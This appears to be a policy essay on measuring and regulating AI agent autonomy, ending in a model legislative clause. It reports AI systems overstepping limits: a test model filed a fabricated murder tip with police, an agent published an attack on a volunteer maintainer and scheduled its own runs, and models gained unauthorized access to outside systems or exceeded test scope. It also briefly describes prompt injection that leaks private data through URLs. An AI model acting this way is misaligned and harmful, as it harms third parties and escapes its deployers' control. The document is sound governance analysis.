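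### Thresholds in the laboratories' safety frameworks

AI developers use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) observed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both based thresholds on whether a model could complete specific multi-step tasks by itself. Anthropic's policy included tasks in which the model did AI research or earned its own revenue. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

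Research gets this attention because a model that could do its developers' work might speed up the creation of its successors. But the evidence on whether a model has reached that point is often limited. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The model had reached the top of most of the autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its staff and concluded that the model could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers.

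Outside evaluators have similar trouble. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on its 38 hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, though it thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an employee interview. METR also judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, but its own measurement was so uncertain that it based this judgment on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend.

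Measuring the acceleration directly does not show what caused it. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI probably caused much of the speed-up but had no decisive evidence.

These thresholds address a real danger, but they can't distinguish between products that use the same model. If the coding agent and the mail agent share a model, either both meet a given threshold or neither does.

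### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They argue that it is a design decision, which a developer can make separately from the agent's capability. They illustrate this with a request for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy. The request, the model and the tools stay the same, and only the user's role changes.

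| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarizes on request | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does part of the work | Edit the plan, or take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Does the work and asks for advice | Comment, pause it and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when blocked or before listed actions | Approve, refuse or supply a password |
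| 5 | Observer | Writes the whole report alone | Read the logs or switch it off |

An assessor can check most of this from the product itself, so the scale does well on the evidence test. It is weaker at measuring danger. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent that can earn money after one click of approval is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs no click. They also worry about users who approve everything without reading it.

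Another difficulty is their definition of a user as whoever issues the initial request, "human or AI". A helper agent that consults its user at every step could therefore be at level 2 with no person in the conversation. A rule that used the levels would have to count only human users.

The level names can also confuse people. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare this scale with an older one by Morris and colleagues, which grades the AI's role instead of the user's. "Consultant" refers to the AI at level 2 on the older scale, but to the user at level 3 on this one.

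Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. A change to the tools or the environment would require renewal, as the repackaging test requires. To find the level, an evaluator would first run the agent on a set of tasks with no user. If its success rate reached a chosen threshold, it would be at level 5. If not, the evaluator would add user approvals, then user advice, and so on until the agent passed.

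This procedure makes the level depend on capability again. Suppose an agent completes 70 percent of easy tasks and 40 percent of hard ones without help, and the threshold for level 5 is 60 percent. The agent would be at level 5 if tested on the easy tasks and at a lower level if tested on the hard ones, even though its design is the same.

### A profile with four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the driving levels to agents in general. Their scale runs from A.0, where the system does only what it is told by its principal (the person or system it works for), to A.5, where it does everything without oversight. At A.3 it does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it does all its tasks alone in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in all others.

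They grade three other dimensions separately: efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter), goal complexity, and generality (the range of tasks the agent can do).

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
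| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy level, but only Claude can act outside a board game. Efficacy captures this difference, and it comes closer to measuring danger than anything else in these design scales.

The levels leave room for disagreement, however. A thermostat could be rated A.1 because it performs a single automated task, or A.5 because it performs all its tasks without oversight. The efficacy grades depend on whether the environment is simulated, physical or "mediated", meaning that the agent affects the world only through people. A coding agent that deletes a company's backups doesn't fit any of the three, because the files are real, the agent handles no physical object and it doesn't act through a person.

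The top grade for goal complexity comes close to measuring goal origin, because it covers agents that generate their own goals without limit. But its definition also includes interpreting underspecified objectives, which a coding agent does whenever someone asks it to "tidy up".

### Reading the code

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) inspect the software around the model instead of running the agent. This costs less and carries no risk that the agent will do harm during the test. In their pilot, three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, as lower, middle or higher on five attributes.

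Many of the scores depend on a particular setting. For example, AutoGen's setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never", and "never" earns the highest autonomy score.

The table shows how many applications received the highest score and how closely the researchers agreed. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

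| Attribute | Condition for the highest score | Applications | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Can run any code | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Can reach the internet and the local machine | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | No limit on exchanges between agents | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Never consults the user | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Keeps no logs | 0 | 0.47 |

The raters' overall agreement was 0.64, which is respectable for a first attempt. The drone scales lack this kind of evidence. But the raters agreed least about what the agent could do, which is what an official would most want to know. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers often add their own tools or a second framework, so AutoGen's settings don't show everything an agent can do.

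The human-input setting can also mislead, because an application may have one agent that talks to the user and several others that work behind it with the setting on "never". Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that seeks approval after trying several tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click. They can't settle this with their method unless they grade the actions too.

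Code inspection can only partly answer the question about feedback loops. An assessor can find the code that returns a tool's result to the model, but Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot capture feedback through the outside world, such as people's replies to the mail agent. They leave goal setting for later work.

Most developers in the pilot kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, though one application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that confines code to a protected container. A regulator could therefore influence many products at once by setting requirements for a framework's defaults.

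### A dial inside the model

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want to measure and adjust a model's dispositions directly. They propose three:

- preference rigidity, meaning how consistently the system keeps the same preferences across tasks, whatever the task needs
- independent operation, meaning how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking
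- goal persistence, meaning how long it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail

Their method would train a probe, a simple formula that estimates a behavioral tendency from the numbers passing through the model. Another probe would supply a direction v in which to push those numbers. At selected layers, the software would replace the internal state h with h + αv, and a controller would adjust α until the first probe's reading matched a target, or setpoint, between −1 and 1. A regulator could then require lower setpoints in critical infrastructure, cap them everywhere or let insurers charge more for higher ones.

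The idea has an advantage over a time horizon, which combines skill with willingness to continue alone. Goal persistence also matters for revocation, because a very persistent agent might keep pursuing a goal after its owner withdrew it. But Boddy and Joseph report no experiments, and an official would need access to the model's internals to check a setting.

The harness could also make a model's low independence setting ineffective. The model might stop and ask for guidance, but AutoGen lets a developer supply an automatic reply when no person answers. If that reply is always "continue", the whole system runs without human guidance.

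### What agents do in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the most detailed study of autonomy in use. It draws on Claude Code sessions and on 998,481 tool calls made through the interface other companies use to build on Anthropic's models.

The median Claude Code turn, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it.

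People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. New users let it act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for users who had completed 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed, and argues that rules should not require approval of every action. That is plausible, though Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in the conclusion. It acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder work, which needs more correction.

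Anthropic compares its longest turns, which last about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, and concludes that people give models less latitude than the models could handle. It warns that the figures aren't directly comparable, and the difference may be smaller than it looks. If an agent works seven times as fast as a person, a task that takes a person five hours takes the agent about 43 minutes.

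For the other companies' agents, Anthropic had Claude score tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions.

| Group of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a system's health during heartbeats | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Monitoring email and alerting staff to urgent messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
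| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Building disguised back doors to steal access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

The heartbeat checks score near the top for autonomy and near the bottom for danger, so a high autonomy score does not by itself indicate danger. The back doors score high on both, but Anthropic suspects that many such cases were security tests.

Anthropic gave Claude no strict criteria for each level and treats its scores as comparisons, not precise measurements. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the figure of 73 percent for tool calls with a human in the loop is probably too high. The sample consists of single tool calls, so it over-represents long jobs and can't show how harmless steps add up to a harmful sequence.

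In the sample, 0.8 percent of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, so the mail agent would take one every time it replied.

A newer study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. A model was again used to judge who made each decision. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, while Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do the work. This comes close to measuring goal origin, and it supports the lawyers' distinction between choosing a goal and choosing a solution, though Claude's share of the planning, about 30 percent, is large enough to matter.

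Each prompt set off about ten actions on average, with about five for people who seemed new to the subject and twelve for experts. The same product therefore acts more autonomously for some customers than for others, and nobody could predict by how much from assessing the product alone.

### Two agents on every scale

Suppose the coding agent and the mail agent use the same model. The coding agent can run any command but asks before irreversible ones, while the mail agent can only read and send mail and never asks. The last three rows give their control profiles.

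| | Coding agent | Mail agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon and research thresholds | Same | Same |
| Feng and colleagues, user's role | 4, approver | 5, observer |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | 3 | 4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, efficacy | 3 | 2 |
| Cihon and colleagues, actions | Higher | Middle |
| Cihon and colleagues, human in the loop | Middle | Higher |
| Boddy and Joseph | Same, unless a developer adjusts the model | Same, unless a developer adjusts the model |
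| Anthropic's scores for the most similar group | Autonomy 4.8, risk 3.6 | Autonomy 7.5, risk 1.7 |
| Loop | Closed within a run | Closed across runs, through people |
| Trigger | The programmer | A clock, then the model's judgment of each message |
| Goal origin | The programmer, with subgoals from the model | The owner, with subgoals from the model |

Some of these placements are debatable. The owner can rewrite the mail agent's instructions between runs, which is more control than level 5 strictly allows. Anthropic's email group includes agents that only alert staff. The mail agent writes to outsiders, so it probably deserves a higher risk score than the group's.

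The scales rank the mail agent and the coding agent differently because they measure different things. Measures of capability can't distinguish the two. Measures of oversight rank the mail agent as more autonomous because nobody approves its replies, while measures of power rank the coding agent higher because it can run any command. An official who wanted stricter rules for "the more autonomous agent" could cite a published scale to justify choosing either one.

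None of the scales grades agents by what starts a run. Feng and colleagues assume that a user's request starts it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note in two of their worked examples that people start AlphaGo's games and that ChatGPT-3.5 needs a person to initiate tasks, but their levels don't include this trigger. Cihon and colleagues have no code flag for it.

Suppose the programmer now schedules the coding agent to run at 2 a.m. every day. Its time horizon and AutoGen settings stay the same. Its place on Feng and colleagues' scale also stays the same, because its design still requires an approver, even though the approver is asleep when it runs.

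Studies of how agents are used have the same gap. Anthropic's figures on turn length, approvals and interruptions come from interactive sessions, in which a person takes part. Its later study also excludes non-interactive runs, which Anthropic describes as "a substantial share of activity".

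## Check the criteria against incidents

Assessors can test the criteria against known incidents. For each one, they work out what started the run, which loops were closed, who set the goal and what caused the harm, then ask which criteria would have flagged the system beforehand. The sample also needs harmless systems, because a criterion that flagged every system would pass a test that used only incidents.

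### The selling program in the 2010 flash crash

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures on an index of American shares, and the group sold them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. According to the regulators' joint report, quoted by TraderPlanet, the program aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

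The first sales went to high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell very quickly, and to other buyers. Trading volume rose, so the program sold faster. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the shortage of buyers then spread from the futures to the shares. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion. Some trades went through at a penny or less and others at $100,000 before prices recovered.

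A person started this program and a person set its goal. Its loop was closed because its own sales were part of the volume it measured. A simple model shows how such a loop can feed itself. Let S(k) be the number of contracts the program sells in minute k, and let other traders exchange O contracts a minute for their own reasons. Suppose each contract from the program changes hands m times within the minute, as buyers pass it on. Then

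S(k+1) = 0.09 × (O + m S(k)).

If 0.09m is below 1, sales settle at 0.09 × O / (1 − 0.09m). The table uses an invented O of 20,000.

| Times each contract changes hands (m) | Program's sales per minute |
|---|---|
| 1 | Settle at 1,978 |
| 5 | Settle at 3,273 |
| 10 | Settle at 18,000 |
| 12 | Never settle, and grow by more than 8 percent a minute |

The program treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more, but trading is also heavy in a panic. A program that slowed down as the price fell would have had the same trigger and goal but would probably have done much less damage, as would a person watching the price. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* notes that the trader could have managed the sale personally, passed it to a broker or sold everything as one block. The program was not the only cause, though, because investors were already nervous about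 European debt.

Neither the trigger question nor the goal question would have flagged this system. The loop question would have, but only because the system has a feedback loop, as a thermostat does. An assessor needed to ask what the program measured and whether that measurement would still mean the same thing once the program started selling.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unintended actions by Claude models on real websites. The actions included submitting a sensitive form and accessing restricted data, and some took place on US government sites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

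In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip marked as spam in the site's records, and that nobody had forwarded it to them. The model's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

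None of these accounts specifies what started the run. Bot Mutiny calls the test automated, and the tip arrived at 11:27 on a Saturday night, so quite possibly nobody was watching. But Anthropic had given the model its assignment, and an assessor who traced the chain of calls back would most likely reach a member of staff. In another case, a model working on an Anthropic researcher's statistics project took data from a state agency without paying the agency's fee. A person had almost certainly started that work. A rule that covers only systems no person starts would therefore probably have missed both cases.

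Goal origin works better for the police tip. The assignment let the model choose its task, so an assessor could have recorded the model as the goal's origin before the first run. The instructions ruled out some subgoals, but none related to a false statement in a form. Goal origin helps less with the statistics project, where the researcher presumably set the goal and the model chose only the means, as nearly every agent does.

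The sharper trigger question (can a person foresee what the system will act on?) also flags the police case, because nobody can foresee what is on a randomly selected page. Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it.

### An agent that kept its own schedule

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh explains that this was routine because the project requires a person who understands the code to take part in every contribution (quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece*, 2026). The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written that accused him of prejudice (Willison, *12th February 2026*, 2026).

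The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a copy of Shambaugh's follow-up post, quotes the operator at length. The agent ran on OpenClaw, and its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The operator had told it to create scheduled reminders for almost everything "and to manage those itself". The agent was therefore partly self-triggered, because it could schedule its own next start. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered something like "you respond, dont ask me".

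Several of the agent's feedback loops were closed. It read and answered people's replies, and it could rewrite the file that described its character. The file contained the line "Don't stand down" and only two firm rules, against being an asshole and against leaking private information. Everything else was "fair game". The rule against being an asshole arguably prohibited the attack on Shambaugh, but the model decided how to apply it.

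The criteria do well on this incident. An assessor who had read the configuration in advance would have found that no person started most runs, that the model chose which projects to approach and that nobody could foresee whom it would deal with. The agent would have passed a test of whether someone could revoke its mandate, because the operator could stop it at any time, but the operator left it running for six days after the post appeared.

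It is less certain who decided to attack Shambaugh. He estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the post, and a 5 percent chance that there was no agent and a person wrote it. The warning signs in the configuration would have been the same in the first two cases.

### Twelve systems in one table

The table adds the five example systems and four more that do little or no harm: adaptive cruise control, a nightly backup that copies everything, a spam filter that learns from its owner's corrections, and the agents that Szeider left without a task. The coding and mail agents count as harmless, assuming they work as described. The taxi counts as harmless because Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

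The test in the EU's drone rule, applied here by analogy, is whether a person can intervene. The driving levels apply only to the two car systems, and the user-role levels of Feng and colleagues apply only to AI agents.

| System | Loop | What starts a run | Who chooses the task | Can a person intervene? | Driving level | User-role level | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Open | Event | Soldier | No | – | – | Kills and maims |
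| Selling program, 2010 | Closed, through the market | Trader | Trader | Yes | – | – | Helped cause a market crash |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 test, 2026 | Closed | Not reported, probably staff | Model | Yes | – | 5 | False murder tip, marked as spam |
| MJ Rathbun, 2026 | Closed, across runs | Its own schedules and people's comments | Model, within a broad brief | Yes | – | 5 | Public attack on a volunteer |
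| Thermostat | Closed | Event | Resident | Yes | – | – | None |
| Driverless taxi | Closed | Passenger | Passenger | Yes | 4 | – | Less than human drivers |
| Coding agent | Closed, within a run | Programmer | Programmer | Yes | – | 4 | None |
| Mail agent | Closed, across runs | Clock | Owner | Yes | – | 5 | None |
| Adaptive cruise control | Closed | Driver | Driver | Yes | 1 | – | None |
| Nightly backup | Open | Clock | Owner | Yes | – | – | None |
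| Spam filter | Closed, by retraining | Event | Owner | Yes | – | – | None |
| Szeider's agents | Closed, across cycles | Researcher | Model | Yes | – | 5 | None |

We can now score each criterion on hits and false alarms. For the foresight criterion, the taxi counts as foreseeable because its route is known.

| Criterion | Harmful systems flagged, out of 4 | Harmless systems flagged, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
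| The loop is closed | 3 | 7 |
| No person starts each run | 2 | 4 |
| A model chooses the task | 2 | 1 |
| Nobody can foresee what it will act on | 3 | 2 |
| Nobody can intervene | 1 | 0 |

A closed loop is a poor warning sign here because it flags a larger share of the harmless systems than of the harmful ones. The foresight question is best at finding harmful systems, but it misses the selling program and wrongly flags the mail agent and the spam filter. Asking whether anyone can intervene raises no false alarms, but it catches only the landmine. People could have stopped the other three harmful systems but didn't do so in time.

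A model chose the task both for Szeider's agents and in the Claude Haiku test. Szeider's agents could only save notes and message a human operator, while the Haiku test ran on the live web. A spam filter handles messages from strangers all day, but the worst it can do is put them in the wrong folder. What a system can reach seems to explain these differences better than its control profile does. Judging systems by reach also produces false alarms, because the taxi and the coding agent can both do serious damage but mostly don't.

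### How much can twelve cases show?

We can infer very little about rates from these counts. The foresight question flagged five systems, three of which were harmful. Flagging five systems at random would catch at least three of the four harmful ones about 15 percent of the time.

The way the sample was selected is a bigger problem than its size. It includes only incidents that somebody noticed and publicized, and a different choice of harmless systems would change the scores. For example, adding ten more harmless tools that read incoming mail would raise the foresight question's false alarms from 2 out of 8 to 12 out of 18.

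Harmful systems are also much rarer in the world than in the table. Suppose one system in a thousand is harmful, and a criterion flags 75 percent of harmful systems and 25 percent of harmless ones. Among 100,000 systems, the criterion would flag 75 harmful ones and 24,975 harmless ones, or 333 false alarms for every hit.

The imbalance can be far greater when the unit is a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for others. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found no serious incidents beyond the same four. A rule that flagged every transcript with such signs would have raised about 2.3 million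 alarms per incident. The search may have missed some incidents, as an earlier, smaller search had missed the fourth. It also left out milder cases like the police tip.

Runs of the same system can also have different outcomes. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access enabled and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The control profile was presumably the same in every run, so the evaluators couldn't have used it to predict which runs would go wrong. At that rate, an assessor who watched five runs would have had a 31 percent chance of seeing none in which the model went out of scope.

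Even a small sample can refute a general claim. The selling program did enormous damage even though people started it and set its goal, so no rule can safely exempt every system of that kind.

### Facts missing from the public reports

If nobody can establish a fact even after an incident, an official has little hope of establishing it before one. After the flash crash of 6 May 2010, regulators could answer all three control questions, though it took them nearly five months. The CFTC's *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS*, the futures regulator's list of its publications on the crash, dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the full findings to 30 September.

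The public knows much less about the Claude cases. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic investigated itself and did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. Anthropic withheld other details at the organizations' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. But it probably has records of what started each run, so an official with the right to see them could apply a trigger test even if outsiders can't.

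For MJ Rathbun, some of the facts may not be recorded anywhere. Shambaugh had logs only of the agent's activity on GitHub. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, an earlier post on Shambaugh's site, The Shamblog, used those logs to show that the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published its attack eight hours in. But Shambaugh suspected that the times of day mostly reflected when American users were online, because the agent was often responding to them. So we can't tell from the logs whether a schedule or a comment started the run that produced the attack.

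The origin of the agent's goals is even harder to establish. The operator doesn't know when "Don't stand down" entered the character file, and Shambaugh thinks the operator and the agent probably each wrote some of it. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. A rule that depended on who wrote the goal couldn't settle this case. It is much easier to establish whether the agent could rewrite its own instructions, because the character file contained an invitation to do so.

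Sometimes the people in charge are wrong about how a system is set up. In Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the real internet. An assessor working from the design would have recorded the process as a simulated network. Trying to open an outside website from inside the test would have exposed the mistake.

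## Write the rule and close its gaps

Officials have started to publish rules and advice that mention the autonomy of AI agents. These texts use "autonomy" for different purposes, so an assessor has to find out different things for each one.

### What current rules ask of an assessor

The EU's AI Act covers machines "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infer from their input how to produce outputs. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) set a very low threshold for autonomy. A program that needs a person to type in its input still counts as autonomous, as long as nobody specifies the output exactly. Only systems that people operate entirely by hand don't. A thermostat would also meet the threshold, but the Act doesn't cover it, because it follows a rule a person wrote and infers nothing.

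The definition settles none of the three control questions. It covers systems whether or not they adapt after deployment, and whether their objectives come from the developer, the training data or interaction with their surroundings. It doesn't address what starts a system.

An assessor therefore has to establish much more about how an agent is used than about how autonomous it is. *AI Agents Under EU Law* compares a customer service agent, which mostly has to meet transparency duties, with an agent that screens job applicants, which is high-risk even if it has the same architecture. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

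Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace it. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the advice's three categories: human in the loop, where a person approves actions before they happen; human on the loop, where a person watches and can intervene; and human out of the loop, where nobody reviews the agent's work. "Loop" here means the person's part in the process, so an agent in any of these categories could have a closed feedback loop.

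An assessor has to establish which of the three categories each action falls into, since one agent's actions can span all three. The assessor also has to find out what the agent can reach. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) lists the NCSC's four levels of network access: the whole internet, an approved list of destinations, only the AI model's own service, and nothing outside the agent's sandbox (a sealed environment). The level of access is much easier to check than whether anyone is really watching the agent.

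Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, separates the two matters more clearly in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which uses "action-space" for what an agent's tools and permissions allow and "autonomy" for how far it can decide how to pursue a goal. An assessor would have to read the agent's instructions, permissions and approval settings. The framework is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes. IMDA's definition of autonomy does not cover what starts a run, but this does appear in a case study of the bank OCBC, whose rule for its agents is "No self-initiation of actions".

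The newest text is advice from two groups that counsel the European Commission on science and ethics. On 16 November 2026 they called for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards where a deployment is high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). Because any one of these conditions is enough, an agent that only checks a server's health all night might need the stronger safeguards. An assessor would also need a definition of "highly autonomous".

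### A model clause

The clause below uses the three control questions to determine which systems it covers, then adds duties that the questions leave out. The deployer is whoever puts the system into use.

1. *Scope.* This clause applies to a system that can take a listed action, if at least one of these conditions holds:
   - Loop: the results of the system's actions can change what it does later.
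   - Trigger: a model judges whether the condition for a listed action is met, or the deployer cannot foresee whom or what the action will affect.
   - Goal origin: a model sets the goal directly behind a listed action.
2. *Listed actions.* These are spending or committing money, deleting data, changing access rights, disclosing private data, running code outside a sandbox, sending or publishing text that no person has written or read, operating equipment that could injure someone, and any other harmful action that nobody can fully undo.
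3. *Permissions.* The deployer must list everything the system may read, change and contact, and must block everything else by means the model cannot alter.
4. *Undoing.* The deployer must state how someone can undo each kind of listed action, and by when. If nobody can, the deployer must limit the number, size and recipients of such actions, or have a person approve each one.
5. *Takeover.* The deployer must name who has to notice a problem, who has to take over, and how long they have. If they don't respond, the system must come to a safe stop.
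6. *Stopping.* The deployer must name someone who can withdraw the system's mandate and halt it at any time, along with any work it has passed to others, and must test this before release.
7. *Tests.* A system that meets the loop condition must be tested on the results of its own actions, one that meets the trigger condition on hostile and unexpected input, and one that meets the goal condition on a sample of the goals it sets.

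### The choices behind it

A system needs to meet only one of the three conditions for the clause to apply. Requiring all three would exempt the selling program in the 2010 flash crash, because a person started the program and set its goal. But nearly every useful agent meets at least one condition, so the clause's coverage depends mostly on its list of actions. That list excludes the thermostat, and it excludes an out-of-office reply because a person wrote the text.

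The main alternative for the trigger is OCBC's rule that its agents work only when a predefined workflow starts them. An assessor can check this in minutes. But a workflow that runs on every incoming email is also predefined, and strangers would still decide what the agent reads.

The goal condition concerns the goal directly behind each action. In Reed and colleagues' account, only the human user sets the overall goal, so a condition about that goal would never apply.

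The duty on permissions requires technical blocks because instructions are unreliable. IMDA recommends making a tool impossible to call rather than telling an agent not to call it. Turner reports that, according to the NCSC, important constraints can disappear during long tasks when software compresses the text the model works from. The deployer has to list what the system may read as well as what it may change, because reading alone can cause a leak. Heaton explains that an attacker can plant instructions in a web page telling an agent to put private data into the next web address it visits.

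IMDA's case study of Dayos, a business software company, shows how a company can divide an agent's work by how easily it can be reversed. About 60 percent of Dayos's internal IT requests, such as password resets, are easy to reverse, and its agent handles them without an engineer. For another 30 percent, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

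A stricter alternative is to ban some actions outright. Hacker and Holweg (2026) propose a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. Such a list would suit a few grave acts, but banning everything irreversible would stop an agent from sending any email.

The takeover duty is based on the driving rules. The main alternative is to let the agent go ahead when nobody answers, but IMDA suggests refusing actions by default when supervisors are unreachable. The clause is worded as "a safe stop" because a taxi can't just stop in the middle of traffic.

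The duty to stop an agent requires more than an off switch. According to Turner, the NCSC warns that halting one may also mean cutting its network access and its connection to the model.

### A rule that ignores autonomy

A legislator could leave out the three conditions and regulate only permissions and harm. *AI Agents Under EU Law* comes close to this, arguing that a provider should start by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, rather than by classifying its architecture. Hacker and Holweg's "traffic light" system would similarly authorize tasks in stages, according to their operational risk.

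Such a rule is harder to avoid, because putting an agent on a schedule doesn't change what it may delete. It would also have done just as well on the twelve systems that were compared with the incidents. With the same list of actions, both rules cover all four harmful systems, along with the taxi, the coding agent, the mail agent and the cruise control, and neither covers the other four.

A permissions rule would cover ordinary automation such as a standing order that pays the same rent on the first of every month, because the order spends money. The model clause would not cover it, because the payment doesn't depend on earlier results, the date and recipient are known, and a person set the goal.

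IMDA's account of risk also supports including autonomy in the rule. It combines how severe a failure would be with how likely it is, and counts the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions towards severity and the agent's autonomy towards likelihood. A rule without autonomy leaves out part of likelihood and has no basis for requiring different tests from different systems. Still, a legislator who is content to exempt standing orders by name and require every test from everyone could reasonably drop the conditions.

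### Three ways around the conditions

Some deployers will legitimately fall outside the clause by replacing an agent with something simpler. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, advises organizations to consider this for repetitive tasks and to ask whether they need the process at all. Other changes would also take a system outside the clause, but without reducing the risk.

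A company could switch its agent from an event trigger to a clock, and argue that everybody can now foresee when it acts. This wording closes the gap:

The condition for an action includes everything that must be true before the system takes it, whether the system waits for a signal or checks on a schedule.

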